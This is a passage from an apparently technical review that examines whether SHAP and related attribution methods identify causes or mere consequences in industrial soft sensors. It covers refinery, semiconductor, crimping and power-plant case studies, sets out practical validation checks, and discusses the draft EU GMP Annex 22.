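A test on artificial data shows one way such failures can happen even when every input is a cause. In *MOXAI*, Heistracher, Wachsenegger and colleagues used a simulated milling machine whose failures follow known formulas. For each failure, their software searched for a similar set of readings that the model would classify as healthy, and recommended those readings as new settings. They then checked the recommendations against the formulas. With decision trees and random forests, 98% of the recommendations prevented the failure, compared with 68% with a neural network. The neural network had detected failures almost as well, with an F1 score (a combined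 measure of missed failures and false alarms) of 0.96 compared with 0.99. The software could also change every input, including some, such as air temperature, that operators in a real workshop might be unable to set.

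## What reports from running plants show

Senoner and colleagues made changes to machines to test whether their attributions pointed to causes. Many studies of running plants do not include such a test. In these studies, researchers train a model on plant records, rank its inputs with SHAP or a related method, and judge the result by whether the ranking looks sensible or the model predicts well.

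### Four soft sensors at one refinery

Between 2022 and 2025, a group based mainly at the University of British Columbia published four soft sensors built on data from the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada. *Soft Sensor Change Point Detection and Root Cause Analysis* (Cao, Gopaluni and colleagues) predicts an unnamed KPI. The other three soft sensors are for the refinery's fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. *Interpretable Soft Sensors using Extremely Randomized Trees and SHAP* (Cao, Ji and colleagues) estimates the 90% cut point of gasoline, the temperature at which 90% of its volume has distilled. *Interpretable Industrial Soft Sensor Design Based on Informer and SHAP* (Cao, Ji and colleagues) estimates a distillation temperature using the Informer, a neural network designed for long sequences. *A Novel Automated Soft Sensor Design Tool for Industrial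 Applications* (Cao, Su and colleagues) estimates the yield of light cracked oil, which goes into gasoline.

| Year | Quantity predicted | Model | R² on test data | Top SHAP feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | unnamed KPI | linear (Bayesian ridge regression) | not reported | feature 9 |
| 2023 | gasoline 90% cut point | extremely randomised trees | 0.79 | feature 1 |
| 2024 | distillation temperature | Informer | 0.88 | 52PI250 |
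| 2025 | yield of light cracked oil | regression on "causal" features | 0.906 | not reported |

For confidentiality, the first two papers identify features only by number, so readers can't judge whether feature 1 is a cause or a consequence. The tag 52PI250 is more informative, because instrument tags usually use PI for a pressure indicator and FC for a flow controller. If the refinery follows this convention, the most influential input is a pressure that operators can only read, while the least influential, 52FC231, is a flow they can set. That flow may still be important despite its low rank, because a model can learn little about the effect of a flow that its controller holds steady.

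The ranking for a single prediction can also differ from the overall one. Feature 1 ranked first overall for the cut point, but feature 5 contributed most to the prediction for the 1,000th sample (about 3 degrees), and feature 7 to that for the 2,000th. The 1,000th sample was probably in the training data, which made up the first 1,453 samples. If so, its SHAP values divide up the laboratory result itself, including any laboratory error, because extremely randomised trees with the paper's settings reproduce their training data almost exactly.

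### From "contribution" to "root cause"

The 2022 study shows most clearly how a statement about a model can turn into one about a plant. Cao and colleagues looked for moments when the KPI shifted abruptly. Their algorithm cuts the series into segments so as to minimise

Σ (value − average of its segment)² + 10 · (number of cuts)

It found 31 shifts. At one of them, sample 1260, the prediction was 0.25 below its average on the standardised scale. Feature 5 had a SHAP value of −0.76, and feature 9 had a value of −0.60. The paper labels feature 5 the root cause because "it has the largest contribution". But the seven other features together must have contributed +1.11, so the net change was small only because large positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled.

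SHAP values also compare a reading with its long-run average, not with its value before the shift. Suppose feature A contributes −0.8 both before and after a shift, while feature B goes from +0.5 to −0.3. B accounts for the whole fall in the prediction, but A has the SHAP value with the larger magnitude afterwards. Subtracting the earlier SHAP values from the later ones would show that only B's contribution changed. In the refinery data, separate plots did show a large change in feature 5, though features 1, 3 and 9 moved at the same time.

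Even the corrected calculation explains only the prediction. If feature 5 were a consequence, like the top thermometer of the methanol column, the same reasoning would still identify it as the root cause. Cao and colleagues use the term "root cause" in their paper's title, but they acknowledge in the discussion that SHAP values generally differ from causal effects and that they cannot tell whether one feature or several caused the shift.

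The 2024 paper makes a different claim, that SHAP helps ensure predictions rest on "sensible data-driven insights rather than spurious correlations". SHAP cannot do this, because it attributes the prediction to whatever correlations the model uses, spurious or not. An engineer may recognise a spurious one in the ranking, but that takes knowledge of the plant.

In the 2025 paper, Cao and colleagues call the inputs themselves causal. Their supervised method combines the current readings into one number, combines that number with its own recent values, and chooses all the weights to maximise the correlation with the yield. They write that this gives the resulting features "a direct causal impact" on the target. In plant A, where nothing has a delay, the combination with the highest correlation is 0.2X + 0.8Z, the ordinary soft sensor, which gives most of the weight to the thermometer reading.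 Their unsupervised method deliberately accepts effects of the target as inputs, because they belong to the target's Markov boundary, so a "causal feature" may be a consequence of the target.

### A Shapley value that follows the production route

In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) built the fixed order of wafer production steps into the Shapley value. They studied a burst of one type of defect at the Albany NanoTech fab in New York State. The data covered 572 wafers, about half of them defective. The fab had made only about 6% of the 23,498 possible measurements per wafer.

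Ordinary Shapley values use every coalition of measurements, including those that correspond to impossible routes, such as forming a pattern without etching. The new method, Trajectory Shapley Attribution, allows only coalitions that start with the first measurement and skip none. If the values must also add up to the full difference in the prediction, only one formula remains:

sᵢ = f(first i measurements real, rest filled in) − f(first i − 1 measurements real, rest filled in)

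The method therefore reveals the measurements in production order and records how much each one changes the predicted probability of a defect. This resembles Frye and colleagues' asymmetric Shapley value with a single production order, but they use the known readings to update the expected values of the later ones, while the Albany method fills in the later ones from similar wafers. Two wafers count as similar if they went through many operations in the same lot. If each went through 100 operations, 60 of them in the same lot as the other, the similarity weight is 60 ÷ (100 + 100 − 60) ≈ 0.43.

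Filling in values from the same lot can hide a fault that affected the whole lot. If every wafer was etched too deeply, the filled-in depth is as abnormal as the real one, and the etching measurement gets almost no attribution. A measurement missing for a wafer gets no attribution, because its value is filled in both before and after its turn in the calculation.

The order could also contribute less than it might seem, because the classifier was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the sum starts at −3 and each of three measurements adds 2. The probability rises from 0.05 to 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95, so the attributions are 0.22, 0.46 and 0.22. The second measurement gets about twice as much as the others only because of its position in the order.

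Miyaguchi and colleagues judged the method partly by its classifier, which caught 80% of the defective wafers when they filled in missing values from similar wafers and 75% when they did not. These figures are hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms, since a classifier that called every wafer defective would catch 100%. They also plotted how the predicted probability of a defect built up along the route. Sudden jumps in the plot suggested possible root causes, and they argue that the fab could have stopped processing some bad wafers months earlier. A good prediction is enough to justify stopping a wafer, but repairing the step that damaged it requires knowing the cause, and nobody changed a step to check whether the suggested causes were right. A jump could also come from a measurement that registers damage from an earlier step, like the scratch count in the Hitachi ABB plant.

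Idé and Miyaguchi (2025), in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis*, later criticised Shapley values for depending on an arbitrary reference point, such as the average wafer. Their method estimates the lowest defect density a wafer could still reach if everything afterwards went as well as possible. Each step's score is the increase in that estimate, so a step that raises it from 2 to 5 scores 3. On the histories of 787 wafers from the same fab, the correlation between predicted and actual defect density (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an earlier method. The earlier method used a linear model and the new one a neural network, so the higher correlation is only weak evidence that the attributions are better.

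The jumps in two example wafers matched unusually long waits at particular tools, and engineers already suspected one of these waits of causing the defects. The match is encouraging but was to be expected, because the model weights each step by the logarithm of the elapsed time, so long waits change its representation of the wafer more by design.

### What an engineer's agreement can prove

Agreement with engineers is useful for detecting flukes. Suppose 100 top-ranked sensors consist of 50 causes, 30 consequences and 20 flukes that are neither. Engineers find 90% of the causes, 90% of the consequences and 10% of the flukes plausible. The 74 plausible sensors then include 45 causes, 27 consequences and 2 flukes. Keeping only these sensors removes 18 of the 20 flukes but leaves the ratio of causes to consequences at five to three.

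The engineers' reasons can be more informative than their approval. "More reflux washes water out of the vapour" and "The top temperature shows how much water is left" are equally true and familiar explanations of why a sensor ranks high. Only the first is a reason to adjust something, because it describes what happens when someone changes the reflux, while the second describes a measurement.

### Choosing inputs by cross mapping

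If a model had only causes as inputs, its attributions could not rank a consequence first. Such a model might also keep working when conditions change, an argument that appears often in the soft-sensor literature. Chen and colleagues tested a way of choosing causal inputs called time-delayed cross mapping. It relies on the idea that an effect carries traces of its causes, so to test whether a sensor influences the KPI, it tries to reconstruct the sensor's past from the KPI:

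1. Describe each moment t by the KPI's last few values, four in one of their cases and seven in the other.
2. Find the moments t₁, t₂, … at which the KPI's recent history looked most similar.
3. Estimate the sensor's reading ξ steps before t as a weighted average, Σ wᵢ · s(tᵢ − ξ), giving the most similar moments the most weight.
4. Calculate the correlation between these estimates and the real readings. This is the strength of the sensor's influence at delay ξ.
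5. Repeat for many delays, including negative ones. If the strength peaks at a negative delay, the KPI probably influences the sensor, so the method ignores that peak and looks for another at zero or later.
6. Use the readings from the chosen delay onwards whose strength exceeds a threshold, and set the threshold to minimise the error on validation data.

A second version also removes the part of the influence that other sensors can account for, leaving an estimate of direct influence.

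Chen and colleagues used two test cases, which they describe as real-world. One was a debutanizer column with seven sensors and 2,194 samples, where the KPI is the butane left in the bottom product. The other was a stirred tank reactor with nine sensors and 2,400 samples, where the KPI is the reactant concentration. All the models in the table below are linear and use the same type of regression. The errors are root mean square errors on the test data, with the KPI scaled from 0 to 1.

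| Choice of inputs | Column, average ± spread | Column, worst | Reactor, average ± spread | Reactor, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.1056 ± 0.0039 | 0.1173 | 0.0951 ± 0.0025 | 0.0998 |
| Cross mapping, total influence | 0.0987 ± 0.0047 | 0.1097 | 0.0767 ± 0.0058 | 0.0908 |
| Cross mapping, direct influence | 0.1025 ± 0.0007 | 0.1032 | 0.0789 ± 0.0021 | 0.0822 |
| Random forest importance | 0.1144 ± 0.0006 | 0.1149 | 0.1287 ± 0.0014 | 0.1309 |
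| All inputs | 0.1215 ± 0.0013 | 0.1232 | 0.1406 ± 0.0032 | 0.1451 |

The total version reduced the average error by 7% for the column and 19% for the reactor compared with correlation. Its results were less stable than correlation's in both cases, while the direct version's were more stable. Part of the gain may come from handling delays, which the correlation method ignored. However, versions of Granger causality and transfer entropy that allow for delays did worse than plain correlation in both cases, so a causal criterion does not guarantee better inputs.

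"Stability" here also refers only to how much the results vary when the boundary between training and validation data moves. That boundary, an arbitrary choice by the engineer, was moved 101 times for the column and 21 times for the reactor, and every model was tested on the same final stretch of records. The spread in the results therefore doesn't show how a model would perform with a new controller or a drifting instrument.

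The method also selected consequences of the KPI. Chen and colleagues say that the KPI influences the column's two bottom temperatures rather than the reverse, yet both versions of the method selected past readings of these temperatures. They suggest that the readings carry information about the KPI's own past. Late time stamps could also explain the selection, since the gas chromatography that measures butane is slow.

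Their explanation of the strongest inputs has the same weakness as the engineers' approval, because it describes good indicators rather than causes. They consider it sensible that the top temperature has a strong causal effect because it "reflects the extent of butane removal", and that a sixth-tray temperature does because it provides information about composition.

To test the effect of including consequences in the reactor case, Chen and colleagues forced the method to accept recent readings of the coolant flow and two temperatures, all of which respond to the KPI. The average error rose from 0.0767 to 0.1117 for the total version and from 0.0789 to 0.0894 for the direct version. They conclude that such readings contain no useful predictive information. But another selection method in the same comparison, based on conditional mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence), also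 used recent readings from these three sensors and had an average error of 0.0865. The higher error may therefore come from the particular combination of inputs rather than from the inclusion of consequences.

### When a consequence stops being a good input

In Plant A, the water content is Y = X + e and the thermometer reading is Z = Y + u. The soft sensor 0.2X + 0.8Z has an error of 0.2e − 0.8u, so its accuracy depends on the thermometer's error, u, as well as on e. A model that uses only the cause, X, has an error of e. The table gives the mean squared errors of both models after a change if nobody refits them.

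| Situation | Model with X and Z | Model with X only | Always guessing the old average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Thermometer starts to read 2 too high | 2.76 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Unmeasured disturbance e rises by 2 | 0.36 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| Controller adjusts X to hold Z constant | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The thermometer is an excellent input in normal operation. When it drifts, the soft sensor predicts less accurately than a fixed guess, but the model that uses only the cause is unaffected. A change in column pressure would have the same effect.

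The watery feed reverses the result, because the thermometer responds to the extra water whatever its origin, while the draw-off rate does not reflect it. Causal inputs are therefore not more stable in general. A model that uses causes depends on the KPI responding to them as before and on the unmeasured causes not changing, while a model that uses a consequence depends on the instrument responding to the KPI as before.

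The last row is the most troublesome for a plant that wants to use its soft sensor for control. Once a controller holds the thermometer reading constant, the only variation left in the water content comes from the thermometer's errors, which the reading can no longer show. The soft sensor's error stays the same size, but the soft sensor now explains only 20% of the variance instead of 90%. The model that uses only the cause does even worse, because the controller now moves X to cancel the disturbances.

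Conditions changed in the refinery data. In the Informer study by Cao and colleagues, a baseline that ignores all inputs had an R² of −0.19 on the test data. If it always predicted the training average, this score means that the average temperature moved by about 2.5 degrees between the training and test periods. Most of the conventional models predicted poorly, with R² values from 0.58 down to below zero, but the paper doesn't compare causal with non-causal inputs. The 2025 study compares its causal features with other methods, and reports a test R² of 0.906 ± 0.008 for the causal features and 0.905 ± 0.018 for a random forest. The spread is smaller with the causal features, but they may include consequences, so the improvement can't be attributed to causality.

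### Inputs chosen by learning, SHAP and correlation

*A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors* (2026), from researchers at Volkswagen and two research institutions, compares ways of choosing inputs on a much larger scale. "Virtual sensor" is another name for a soft sensor. The main dataset contains 1,713 signals recorded over 287 hours of driving in an electric Audi, and the model predicts 16 of the car's quantities, such as temperatures, voltages and torques. During training, the model learns a score for how relevant each signal is to each quantity, then discards signals with low scores. The researchers compared this selection with SHAP, correlation and random choice, keeping about the same share of signals each time. They repeated the test on a public set of road-traffic measurements.

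| Choice of inputs | Car, mean squared error | Traffic, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.601 | 0.319 |
| Correlation | 0.267 | 0.492 |
| SHAP | 0.209 | 0.311 |
| Learned with the model | 0.121 | 0.282 |

For the car, each method discarded about 98% of the signals. SHAP did better than correlation in both tests, as expected, since it accounts for how the model uses its inputs. Correlation did worse than random choice on the traffic data, perhaps because the most correlated road sensors largely repeat one another. The learned scores did best, but they had an advantage because the model had adapted to them during training.

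This comparison supports using SHAP to shorten a list of inputs for prediction, at least when learning the selection is impractical. It doesn't test whether any of the methods selects causes rather than consequences. The researchers found that the learned selections agreed well with expert judgement. In their example, the model estimates torque from engine speed, vehicle speed and acceleration. An expert would expect these signals to be useful, but at least one of them, acceleration, is a consequence of the torque the motor applies.

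## What engineers need before a learned signal goes into a soft sensor

The signals chosen for the Audi model agreed with expert judgement, but a soft sensor's inputs also have to be reliable when an instrument drifts or a new controller starts up. Judging whether they will be requires people who can read attributions correctly and checks that don't depend on opinion. Studies with plant staff have so far measured opinions more than performance.

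### Studies with operators and process experts

For *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues interviewed five operators at the coal-fired power plant in Boxberg, Germany, in September 2023. The operators had between a few months and 40 years of experience. The researchers showed them a dashboard that explains alarms from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces current readings badly. For each alarm, the dashboard showed similar past situations, a ring chart of how much each signal contributed, a signal's actual trend beside the expected one, and related alarms from the control system. In interviews of about 15 minutes, the operators rated each element from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful).

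All five operators gave the ring chart the highest rating because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. They also agreed that the system should alert them but never intervene by itself. But these are opinions about a demonstration, and nobody compared how well the operators diagnosed a fault with a known cause with and without the chart.

The ring chart, the element they liked best, is also exposed to smearing, the spread of a fault's score onto healthy sensors. It adds up each signal's reconstruction error, much as a contribution plot does. If the autoencoder behaved like the PCA model of the tank with the broken level gauge, the chart would assign most of the fault's score to the two healthy flow meters. The trend chart would not reveal the mistake, because its "expected" line comes from the same reconstruction. It would show the healthy inflow 0.67 below that line.

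The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, a European research project. According to its guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, feature importance often rests on correlations, whereas operators think about causes. Operators also tend not to separate the model from its explanation, so they may take a good prediction as proof of a good explanation. The guidebook reprints a common questionnaire for evaluating explanations, with nine statements such as "The explanation was easy to understand". An operator could agree with all nine after mistaking consequences for causes. The project recommends combining surveys with observation and realistic tasks, which could reveal such a mistake if the right answer is known.

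Expert opinions are more informative when the experts form them before seeing the attribution. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, took this approach for crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal around the end of a wire. A sensor records the force throughout each stroke. The researchers made 1,617 crimps and deliberately spoiled about half by cutting off strands or stripping the wire to the wrong length. A random forest classified 95.9% of the test crimps correctly.

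Hofmann and colleagues' software explains a result by averaging the SHAP values in each of four phases of the stroke and colouring the force curve accordingly. The experts received a curve labelled with its fault, rated from 0 to 3 how strongly each phase indicated that fault, and described the physics. Hofmann and colleagues compared the ratings with the colours and concluded that the ratings confirmed the explanations. The comparison was qualitative, as it was in *Transparent machine learning for crimp force monitoring using phase based SHAP explanations*, which presents the same approach. Such a comparison can show that the model relies on the same part of the curve as the experts, but not that the colours help an expert find more faults.

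The experts' question, which phase "most clearly indicates" the fault, is the right one here. Missing strands change the force, so the whole curve is a consequence of the fault, and adjusting the curve would not repair the crimp.

The colours also depend on the choice to average the SHAP values in each phase instead of adding them up, and the experts had no way to check that choice. For crimps with two missing strands, the average SHAP value per point was 0.0037 while the press was bending the terminal round the wire and 0.0029 while it was compressing the two together. But the bending phase has 75 points and the compression phase 195, so their totals are about 0.27 and 0.57. Using totals would have made compression the most important phase. When the researchers retrained the model with one phase altered or removed, only the model without the compression phase was much less accurate, at about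 86%.

Bobek and colleagues, whose project covers predictive maintenance, are wary of judging explanations by how well they match what experts know, arguing that an explanation that repeats existing knowledge is closer to confirmation. They want methods that extract new knowledge, pass information both ways between people and the system, let experts contest a result, and lead to action. These design requirements come from the project's experience and haven't been tested on users. Asking for new knowledge also creates a difficulty, because an engineer surprised by a ranking can't tell from the surprise alone whether it is a discovery or an error.

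Experts can also approve a long series of errors. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug manufacturer used an AI tool to rate the risk of production incidents. Each rating looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the client sorted several months of ratings by site, they found that one site had never received a high rating. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this one did packaging, so the words the tool associated with high risk did not appear. This is one consultant's anecdote, but it shows why plausibility is a weak test even when experts apply it to every output.

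Researchers can measure performance directly. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) recorded how well people detected faults in images and tracked their eye movements. The participants were students, the highlights were centred perfectly on the faults, and the researchers warn against generalising to other domains. The study's design would be more useful to a process plant than its findings. A simulator like the one at the training centre where Dix and colleagues held their interviews would suit such a trial. Half of the operators would see an attribution for a simulated fault, all would say what they would adjust, and the researchers would count the adjustments that could not have worked.

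### How a soft sensor project usually runs

Lawrence and colleagues describe how companies develop soft sensors. A panel operator, a process engineer, a control engineer and a project manager first agree on the aims and the expected savings. They choose inputs using process knowledge or, if they lack it, a statistical method such as the lasso, which drops inputs that add little to the prediction. They delete rows with outliers, missing values or no laboratory result, and try a linear model before anything more complex. If the soft sensor's estimates stay close to the laboratory results during a trial period, it becomes the measuring device in a control loop.

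This procedure repeatedly tests the prediction but never the direction of causation. Lawrence and colleagues say the team should look for inputs with a "noteworthy influence" on the output, but the lasso selects inputs that help predict the output, whether they influence it or respond to it. With a mild penalty and enough data, it would keep the thermometer in plant A and give it a coefficient of about 0.8. Whether that is a problem depends on how the plant uses the estimate.

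### Three uses of the same estimate

The least demanding use of a soft sensor is to estimate a quantity between laboratory results. The estimate only has to be right for the present, so a consequence of the quantity is an acceptable input and often the best one. In plant A, adding the thermometer reading Z to a model that has only the draw-off rate X cuts the mean squared error for the water content Y from 1.00 to 0.20. The thermometer must keep responding to the water content as it did in the training data, and its reading must arrive in time for the estimate.

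A consequence is also acceptable in a soft sensor that feeds a controller. Suppose the controller moves the draw-off rate to hold the estimate at zero, its average, and disturbances last long enough for it to respond fully. Since Z = X + e + u, where e stands for the other causes of Y and u for the thermometer's error,

- the estimate is 0.2X + 0.8Z = X + 0.8(e + u)
- the controller sets X = −0.8(e + u)
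- the water content is Y = X + e = 0.2e − 0.8u

The variance of the water content falls from 2.00 to 0.20. If the soft sensor used only the cause, the controller would hold X constant and the variance would fall only to 1.00, because the estimate would not respond to a watery feed.

However, the controller must act on a cause of the KPI, and its action must affect the temperature reading only through the KPI. Adjusting the column pressure could bring the temperature back to normal without drying the methanol.

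A faulty measurement of a consequence also does more damage in a control loop. If the thermometer reads 1 too low, the estimate is 0.8 too low, which doesn't affect the product if nobody acts on it. In a loop, the controller raises the draw-off rate until the estimate is back on target, and the methanol then contains 0.8 more water than it should. The estimate looks correct to the operators until the next laboratory result arrives.

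A consequence is not acceptable as an input when the model is used to decide what to change, however much it improves the prediction. Even an engineer who leaves the thermometer alone can still go wrong by reading the draw-off rate's coefficient of 0.2 as its effect. That engineer would cut the draw-off rate by five units, expecting to remove one unit of water, but would remove five.

Consequences can still help an engineer decide where to look, which is what the Boxberg operators wanted the ring chart for. The engineer then needs to work out which settings could have produced the reading and test them.

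### Checks on the records

The checks are in order of when an engineer can carry them out, starting with those that need no model.

1. Establish where each sensor is and what it responds to. An engineer should be able to explain why a reading rises without looking at the model. In plant A, the draw-off rate rises when operators increase it, and the thermometer reading rises when the methanol contains more water. X is therefore a possible cause and Z a consequence, which the records alone could not have shown. An input fails if nobody knows what its tag measures, or if the tag turns out to be a calculation that already includes the KPI. Plain names help: the Boxberg operators asked for them because younger colleagues could not read the coded sensor names at a glance.

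2. Check that each reading is available in time. The engineer can rebuild the test data using only the values that had reached the historian when each estimate was due. If the error jumps, the model depended on readings that arrive too late. In the worst case for plant A, the thermometer value is so old that it has no connection with the current state of the column. The mean squared error is then 3.08, compared with 2.00 for always guessing the average.

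3. Look for leakage from the laboratory result, meaning inputs that already contain the answer. A useful question is whether the reading would have been different if the laboratory had lost the sample. The thermometer reading would not, so it is a legitimate consequence. A set point that operators changed after seeing the result would, and so would a historian column that fills the gaps by drawing a straight line to the next result. Leakage typically looks like accuracy that is too good for the instruments. In plant A, X and Z can explain at most 90% of the variance, so an R² of 0.99 on plenty of new data would be a sign of leakage.

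4. Check the controller mode. The engineer should look up the historian's mode tags for the training period and ask the control engineers what they plan to change. Suppose a new loop in plant A adjusts the column pressure to hold the top temperature constant, without affecting the water content. If Z stays at its average of 0, the estimate keeps only 0.2X. Its error is 0.8X + e, with a mean square of 1.64, and a watery feed that raises the water content by 2 does not move it at all.

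Operators can easily mistake this last failure for an improvement, because the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 1.34 to 0.20 and the trend looks steady. A loop that holds Z constant by moving the draw-off rate makes the thermometer trace just as flat, but in that case the water content is actually steady. Operators need laboratory results to tell the two cases apart.

### Checks on the fitted model

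5. Compare signs and sizes with known physics, moving the inputs together as the plant would. Plant A's coefficient of 0.2 for the draw-off rate looks five times too small. But an extra unit of draw-off also raises the thermometer reading by 1, so the estimate rises by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, which is the true effect. A coefficient that looks wrong in isolation can therefore be harmless. A total response with the wrong sign is more serious, and may mean that the model has learned what a controller does instead of what the process does.

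6. Test the model on whole campaigns left out of the training data. A campaign is a period of production with one recipe or type of feed. Suppose that in one campaign plant A runs at a higher pressure, which adds 1 to the top temperature at any given water content. The estimate is then always 0.8 too high, and the mean squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.84. A random split would spread rows from this campaign over both the training and the test data and could hide the problem. The packaging site in Bhandari's example was in effect a campaign on which nobody had tested the tool.

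7. Make each sensor fail in the data. Because project teams usually delete outliers and missing values before fitting, the model may never have encountered a broken instrument. The engineer can overwrite one column at a time with a frozen value, an offset or a blank, and see what happens to the estimate. An offset of 1 in Z shifts plant A's estimate by 0.8, which is small enough to look like a real change in the methanol. A thermometer that drops to the bottom of its scale is less dangerous because operators will probably notice the absurd estimate.

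The same calculation shows how large the offset must be before a faulty thermometer is worse than no thermometer. With an offset of d, the mean squared error is 0.20 + 0.64d². This exceeds the error of 1.00 for the model with X only when d is greater than about 1.12. So an offset of 1 is a reason to recalibrate the thermometer, but removing the thermometer from the model would make the estimates slightly worse.

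### Checks in the running plant

8. Carry out a step test before using the model to decide what to change, or before letting a controller act on its estimate. Operators move the setting, wait for the effect to develop, and compare laboratory results at the old and new values. The wait can be long: in pulp digesters, according to EXPLAIN Project, changes take several hours to show an effect. In plant A, a one-unit step in the draw-off rate changes the water content by 1, but the other causes scatter it with a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the plant needs about 16 independent laboratory results at each setting, or 16 days at two results a day. A step of two units needs only about four results at each setting, or four days in total, if the product can tolerate it.

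The engineer should judge a step test by the laboratory results, not the soft sensor's estimate. If the estimate changes but the laboratory results do not, as would happen if someone heated a thermometer probe, that is the clearest sign that the setting is no use for control. A soft sensor that only fills in between laboratory results does not need a step test.

9. Monitor the estimate and have a fallback ready. Each new laboratory result should be compared with the estimate for the time of sampling, and the engineer should track both the average and the spread of the differences. The table shows why both are necessary. It ignores laboratory error.

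| Situation in plant A | Average of estimate minus laboratory result | Standard deviation of the differences | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Thermometer reads 1 too high | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| New loop holds Z constant, Y unaffected | 0 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| Fallback model with X only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After five laboratory results, or two and a half days, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2, so a shift of 0.8 is easy to detect. The new loop leaves the average at zero but almost triples the spread, so an engineer who watched only the average would miss the change.

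The right response also depends on the fault. Subtracting 0.8 from the estimate corrects the offset until someone repairs the thermometer, while switching to the fallback model, which uses only X, would make the estimates worse. With the new loop there is no constant error to subtract, so the fallback is the better choice. If a controller uses the estimate, operators can hold the draw-off rate steady and request extra samples. A fallback must not depend on the failed instrument.

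Lawrence and colleagues describe routine corrections like the one at the Slovnaft refinery as more popular than retraining the model. These corrections can hide a slow drift, because each one makes the next difference small again. Engineers should therefore also track the running total of the corrections. If it keeps growing in one direction, an instrument or the process is changing.

### What Annex 22 asks about feature attribution

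Some of these checks may become official requirements for manufacturers of medicines. The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) is due to get a new annex on artificial intelligence, Annex 22. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates.

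Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a draft in early November 2026. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, EMA (2026) expected to publish the final document by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting listed publication for early 2027. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors still planned to give the Commission a final text by the end of 2026.

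The consultation text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It has two clauses on explainability:

- Clause 8.1 asks that, during testing, systems record the features that contributed to each classification or decision. Where applicable, manufacturers should use feature attribution, such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools such as heat maps.
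- Clause 8.2 asks for a review of these features before anyone approves the test results, to ensure that the model relies on "relevant and appropriate features".

The draft does not require these features to be causes, and it does not specify a value function for SHAP. Plant A's thermometer should pass the review, because it is a relevant and appropriate input for estimating water content. A manufacturer could therefore follow both clauses and still misread the ranking as a list of things to adjust.

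Other clauses deal more directly with the failures in plant A. Clause 10.1 puts both the model and the process under change control, so engineers would have to assess whether the new pressure loop calls for a retest. Under clause 10.4, they would have to check regularly that the inputs are still within the range the manufacturer intended for the model. A thermometer stuck at its average reading would be well within that range, so they would also have to monitor the spread of the readings to catch it. The draft also calls for independent test data that cover all relevant subgroups, such as sites and equipment, and suggests that a model might return "undecided" instead of a prediction when its confidence is very low.

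Under Clause 3.3, a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision should monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any other manual process. This monitoring would provide evidence about the operator's judgement, which the ratings from Boxberg could not.

The draft applies only to static models, which do not incorporate new data during use. Under the draft, models that learn continuously should not be used in critical applications. A literal reading could also rule out a soft sensor that corrects itself after every laboratory result, although a manufacturer could perhaps keep the model fixed and handle each correction as a controlled change. The restriction may change, because EMA asked experts at a mid-2026 workshop how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how manufacturers should validate them, according to its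 *Good manufacturing practice* (2026).
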